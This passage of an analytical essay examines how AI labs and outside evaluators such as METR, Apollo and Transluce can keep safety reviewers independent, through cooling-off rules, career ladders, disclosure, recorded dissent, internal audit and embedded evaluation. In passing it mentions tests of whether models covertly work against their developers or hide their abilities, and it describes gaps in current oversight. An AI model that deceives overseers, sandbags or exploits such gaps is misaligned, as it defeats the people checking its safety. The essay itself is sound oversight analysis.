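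The case for restricting reviewers who want to leave for the builders is stronger, because patent examiners favoured their future employers. But a waiting period only delays the reward. In the earlier example, the job was worth an extra $500,000. If that means $100,000 a year for five years, a one-year wait reduces it to $400,000. An objection that lowers the reviewer's chance of the job by ten percentage points then costs her $40,000 instead of $50,000. The wait may help more if the manager she hoped to please is likely to have moved on by then.

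A lab could take a reviewer off the builders' models as soon as she applies to join their team. American federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. However, the lab's rule would not affect a reviewer who hopes for a job but has not yet applied, as may have been the case with some lenient patent examiners.

The best-known cooling-off law, section 206 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, restricts accounting firms rather than individual employees. It bars a firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on the company's audit for that firm during the year before the new audit began. These executives are the chief executive, chief financial officer, controller, chief accounting officer and anyone in an equivalent post.

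The accountant may still take the job, but her old firm loses the client for a time. This gives the firm a reason to watch for auditors who are getting too friendly with a client. But the rule does not apply if the client hires her for a more junior post, or if someone moves from the client to the audit firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods in both directions for people who move between AI companies and the firms that audit them. A rule like section 206 would cause more problems in this field than in accounting, because only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a lab hired one senior person from the best of them, that organisation could not evaluate the lab for a year. The lab might see this as an advantage if it disliked the evaluator.

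### Careers, pay and disclosure

A separate career ladder would let reviewers rise to the same grades and salaries as builders without asking the builders for a job. This lowers W, the extra value of a builder's job in the formula used earlier. If senior reviewers rather than builders decide promotions, an objection also does less damage to a reviewer's career. Unlike a ban on transfers, a good ladder also attracts recruits.

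The main drawback, apart from the expense, is that reviewers who spend ten years on the ladder may forget how to build a model, or know only how people built them ten years ago. The lab could give them short spells of building, preferably on models they won't review. The ladder also fails if reviewers and builders ultimately report to the same boss. OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who was also responsible for research, so the person in charge of any such ladder there would also have had models to release.

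Paying reviewers for good reviews would counter the temptation to promote people who cause little trouble. But the lab would need a way to measure the quality of reviews. Counting objections would lead reviewers to raise trivial ones. The lab could instead count faults that later appear in released models, but these may take years to emerge, and a careless reviewer of a harmless model would score well.

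A lab can test its reviewers by planting faults in practice cases and counting how many each reviewer finds. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of planted faults on average and another finds 60%. With ten faults each, the weaker reviewer would do at least as well as the stronger about 22% of the time. With 50 each, this would happen only about 2% of the time, but someone has to invent 50 realistic faults and reviewers have to spend time looking for them. Reviewers may also become good at finding the kinds of fault their colleagues tend to plant.

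A lab could also pay reviewers in cash instead of equity, so that delaying a release would not directly cost them money. Reviewers would lose the mild incentive for caution that shares provide. The larger problem is that equity in a fast-growing lab may be worth far more than a salary, so the lab would have to pay a lot of cash to keep good reviewers from becoming builders.

Disclosing interests is easier than any of these measures. A reviewer could list her equity, the parts of the model she worked on, her close relationships with builders and any applications to join their teams. Her manager could then decide which work to assign her, and readers of her report could decide how much to trust it. Outside evaluators have gone further with disclosure than labs appear to have. Several have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest and the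 conditions of each evaluation.

METR disclosed that some people on one project had "close personal relationships with AI company staff", and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted lab employees. It promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest. Disclosure is useful, but it doesn't remove the friendships, and readers have no good way to tell how much to discount a finding because its author is friends with someone at the lab. Shared beliefs are even harder to disclose, because the people who hold them don't regard them as interests.

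### Recorded dissent and protection from retaliation

A lab could require the person who approves a release to get every reviewer's objection in writing, answer it, and send both to the board. This would mainly give reviewers more influence over the decision. Under such a rule, the GPT-4o testers who felt that something was slightly off would have had to write down their impression, and the person approving the release would have had to explain why the test scores mattered more.

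A written record can also improve a reviewer's career prospects, because she can later prove that she was right. In the earlier example, an objection cost her $50,000 in lost opportunities and was worth $80,000 if other employers knew about it. She gains only if the chance that they find out exceeds 62.5%. A confidential file would not make that chance high enough by itself, but directors could use it when deciding on promotions.

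Written dissent can become a ritual, with reviewers objecting to everything to protect themselves. Companies that fear lawsuits may also want fewer written warnings in their files, since these could become evidence. In November 2026, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A reviewer, however, might think an executive is more likely to take a warning seriously if a court could one day read it.

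Reviewers also need protection if they take an objection further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most release reviewers should therefore qualify, but the protection does not extend to outside auditors. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

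This helps with the worst cases, but the threshold is high. A reviewer's concern that a test was sloppy, or that a release should wait two weeks, may not meet it. The list of people she may report to does not include outside evaluators.

That omission matters because OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and the firings could have that effect even if they were justified.

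### Internal audit

Internal audit gives the board its own source of information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses a common scheme with three "lines". Staff who make the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists who advise and challenge them form the second, which includes most of a lab's release reviewers. Internal auditors form the third. They check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, usually without judging the product themselves, and report to the board rather than to senior managers.

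Auditors could therefore find out things that a release reviewer would struggle to report, such as whether managers regularly shorten her tests. Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive whistleblowers' complaints. He acknowledges that an audit department slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on its staff. The companies that used internal audit to train future managers show how capture can happen even when the reporting lines are correct.

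Labs might not need to recruit AI specialists for every kind of internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model, of the technical systems around it, and of the way a company makes decisions. Model audits need scarce AI specialists and go out of date quickly. Ordinary computer security and IT auditing skills are mostly enough to audit the surrounding systems, and auditing decisions requires few technical tools.

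Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters were a failure in the systems around the model, and an auditor from a bank or a hospital could probably have found it. Such an auditor would have had no old friends among the builders and no plans to join them, but would have been much less useful for judging whether a model was hiding its abilities.

Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief audit executive inside the company and some specialists from outside, because staff auditors are less of a security risk but outsiders are more independent. Timing is also difficult, since major models come out roughly every 110 days by the estimate they use. An annual audit would therefore cover about three releases, most of them already in use.

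Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require an audit department, and Gomez and colleagues note that companies may choose how to organise this work. Under the code, signs of a healthy risk culture include suitable incentives and sufficient independence for the staff who assess risks. The code is one of the few official texts on lab employees' independence, but it contains no cooling-off period and no rule on reviewers' next jobs.

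A separate provision of the code commits signatories to using qualified independent outside evaluators for their riskier models, but lets them go without if they search early and cannot find any. That exception makes sense in a small field, but it weakens the rule most when qualified evaluators are hardest to find.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested models for a few days before a release. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days but got only four. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

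In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A harsh report could damage that partnership, though Faculty's staff may never think about this. Faculty is in a similar position to an accountant whose firm also sells the client consulting.

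Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and argued that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the lab. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

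On 15 October Anthropic announced a much stronger arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them.

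OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table lists the terms at both labs, taken from Reuters and from statements by OpenAI and the evaluators that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
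| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
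| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms give assessors far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This requirement would probably deter a junior reviewer from telling Apollo in private that her manager ignored her.

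Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but it can't ask for them simply because a finding is unfavourable. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

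thezvi welcomed the four choices but noted that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For reviewers' independence, that is the most important gap. Apollo may discover that a model behaves badly, but nobody on the list has the job of finding out whether an OpenAI reviewer had already said so. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, so METR could look into this if Anthropic's staff are willing to talk. Anthropic has encouraged them to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

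### Outsiders from the same pool

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because even the New York Fed, which had legal powers that METR lacks, deferred to the banks it supervised. METR's staff now have desks among Anthropic employees, whose explanations they need and whom many of them would probably like.

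El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR began as part of a research centre run by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI committee that can delay a release. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met those they assess.

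Former lab employees don't always agree with the lab they left. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she would be more effective outside the company. Evaluation organizations may therefore attract the employees who disagreed most with a lab, though these people may still share its assumptions about which dangers matter.

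Outside reviewers are better protected against pressure over pay and promotion because lab managers don't decide their bonuses. The evaluator METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It is funded by donations and says it accepts none from the companies it evaluates or their employees. It raised $71 million in six months, so it doesn't urgently need money from labs.

METR depends on the labs for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and has said that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. There is some evidence that such a concern has already influenced a report. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But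 they also said, according to Reuters, that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

They may have been right, since a slightly gentler report could lead to several more investigations, and the public might learn more overall. A reviewer inside a lab reasons similarly when she softens a sentence so that builders will keep talking to her. Moving the reviewer outside the lab replaces her hope of a job with a hope of future access. That temptation may be weaker for each person, but it affects her whole organisation.

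A former lab employee who joins an evaluator may still hold vested shares in the lab. If a harsh report lowers their value, she loses money just as a current employee would. She could sell the shares before starting, although shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. If she still holds them, she should not work on assessments of that company. METR refuses donations from lab employees, which protects its budget from this kind of influence, but that rule doesn't cover shares held by its own staff.

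The companies also worry about people moving between labs and evaluators, but their concern is that embedded staff will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets but somewhat weaken independence. An employee is unlikely to speak freely if a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who sees only one lab has nothing to compare that lab's explanations with.

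Rival labs can test each other's models, and their staff don't depend on the other lab for their jobs in the way internal reviewers do. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI presented the exercise as a way to keep testing models against new and challenging scenarios. It covered only models that were already public, so it couldn't have delayed their release. Both companies also knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which may have encouraged politeness.

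A remaining weakness is that labs choose their evaluators. Suppose a lab is considering three evaluators, each with an independent 50% chance of accepting a doubtful safety case. If the lab can tell in advance which way each is leaning, it has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of finding at least one that will accept the case, even if all three are honest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for auditors, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

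The proposal also calls for governments to create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and it suggests consortia for when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. In a consortium, a former model builder could work with a nuclear safety engineer and an accountant, who would be less likely to share her assumptions. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so evaluators have helped to design the rules for their own profession. Their knowledge probably improved the proposal, but an auditor of auditors with any real power would need some people who had never worked for an evaluator or a lab.
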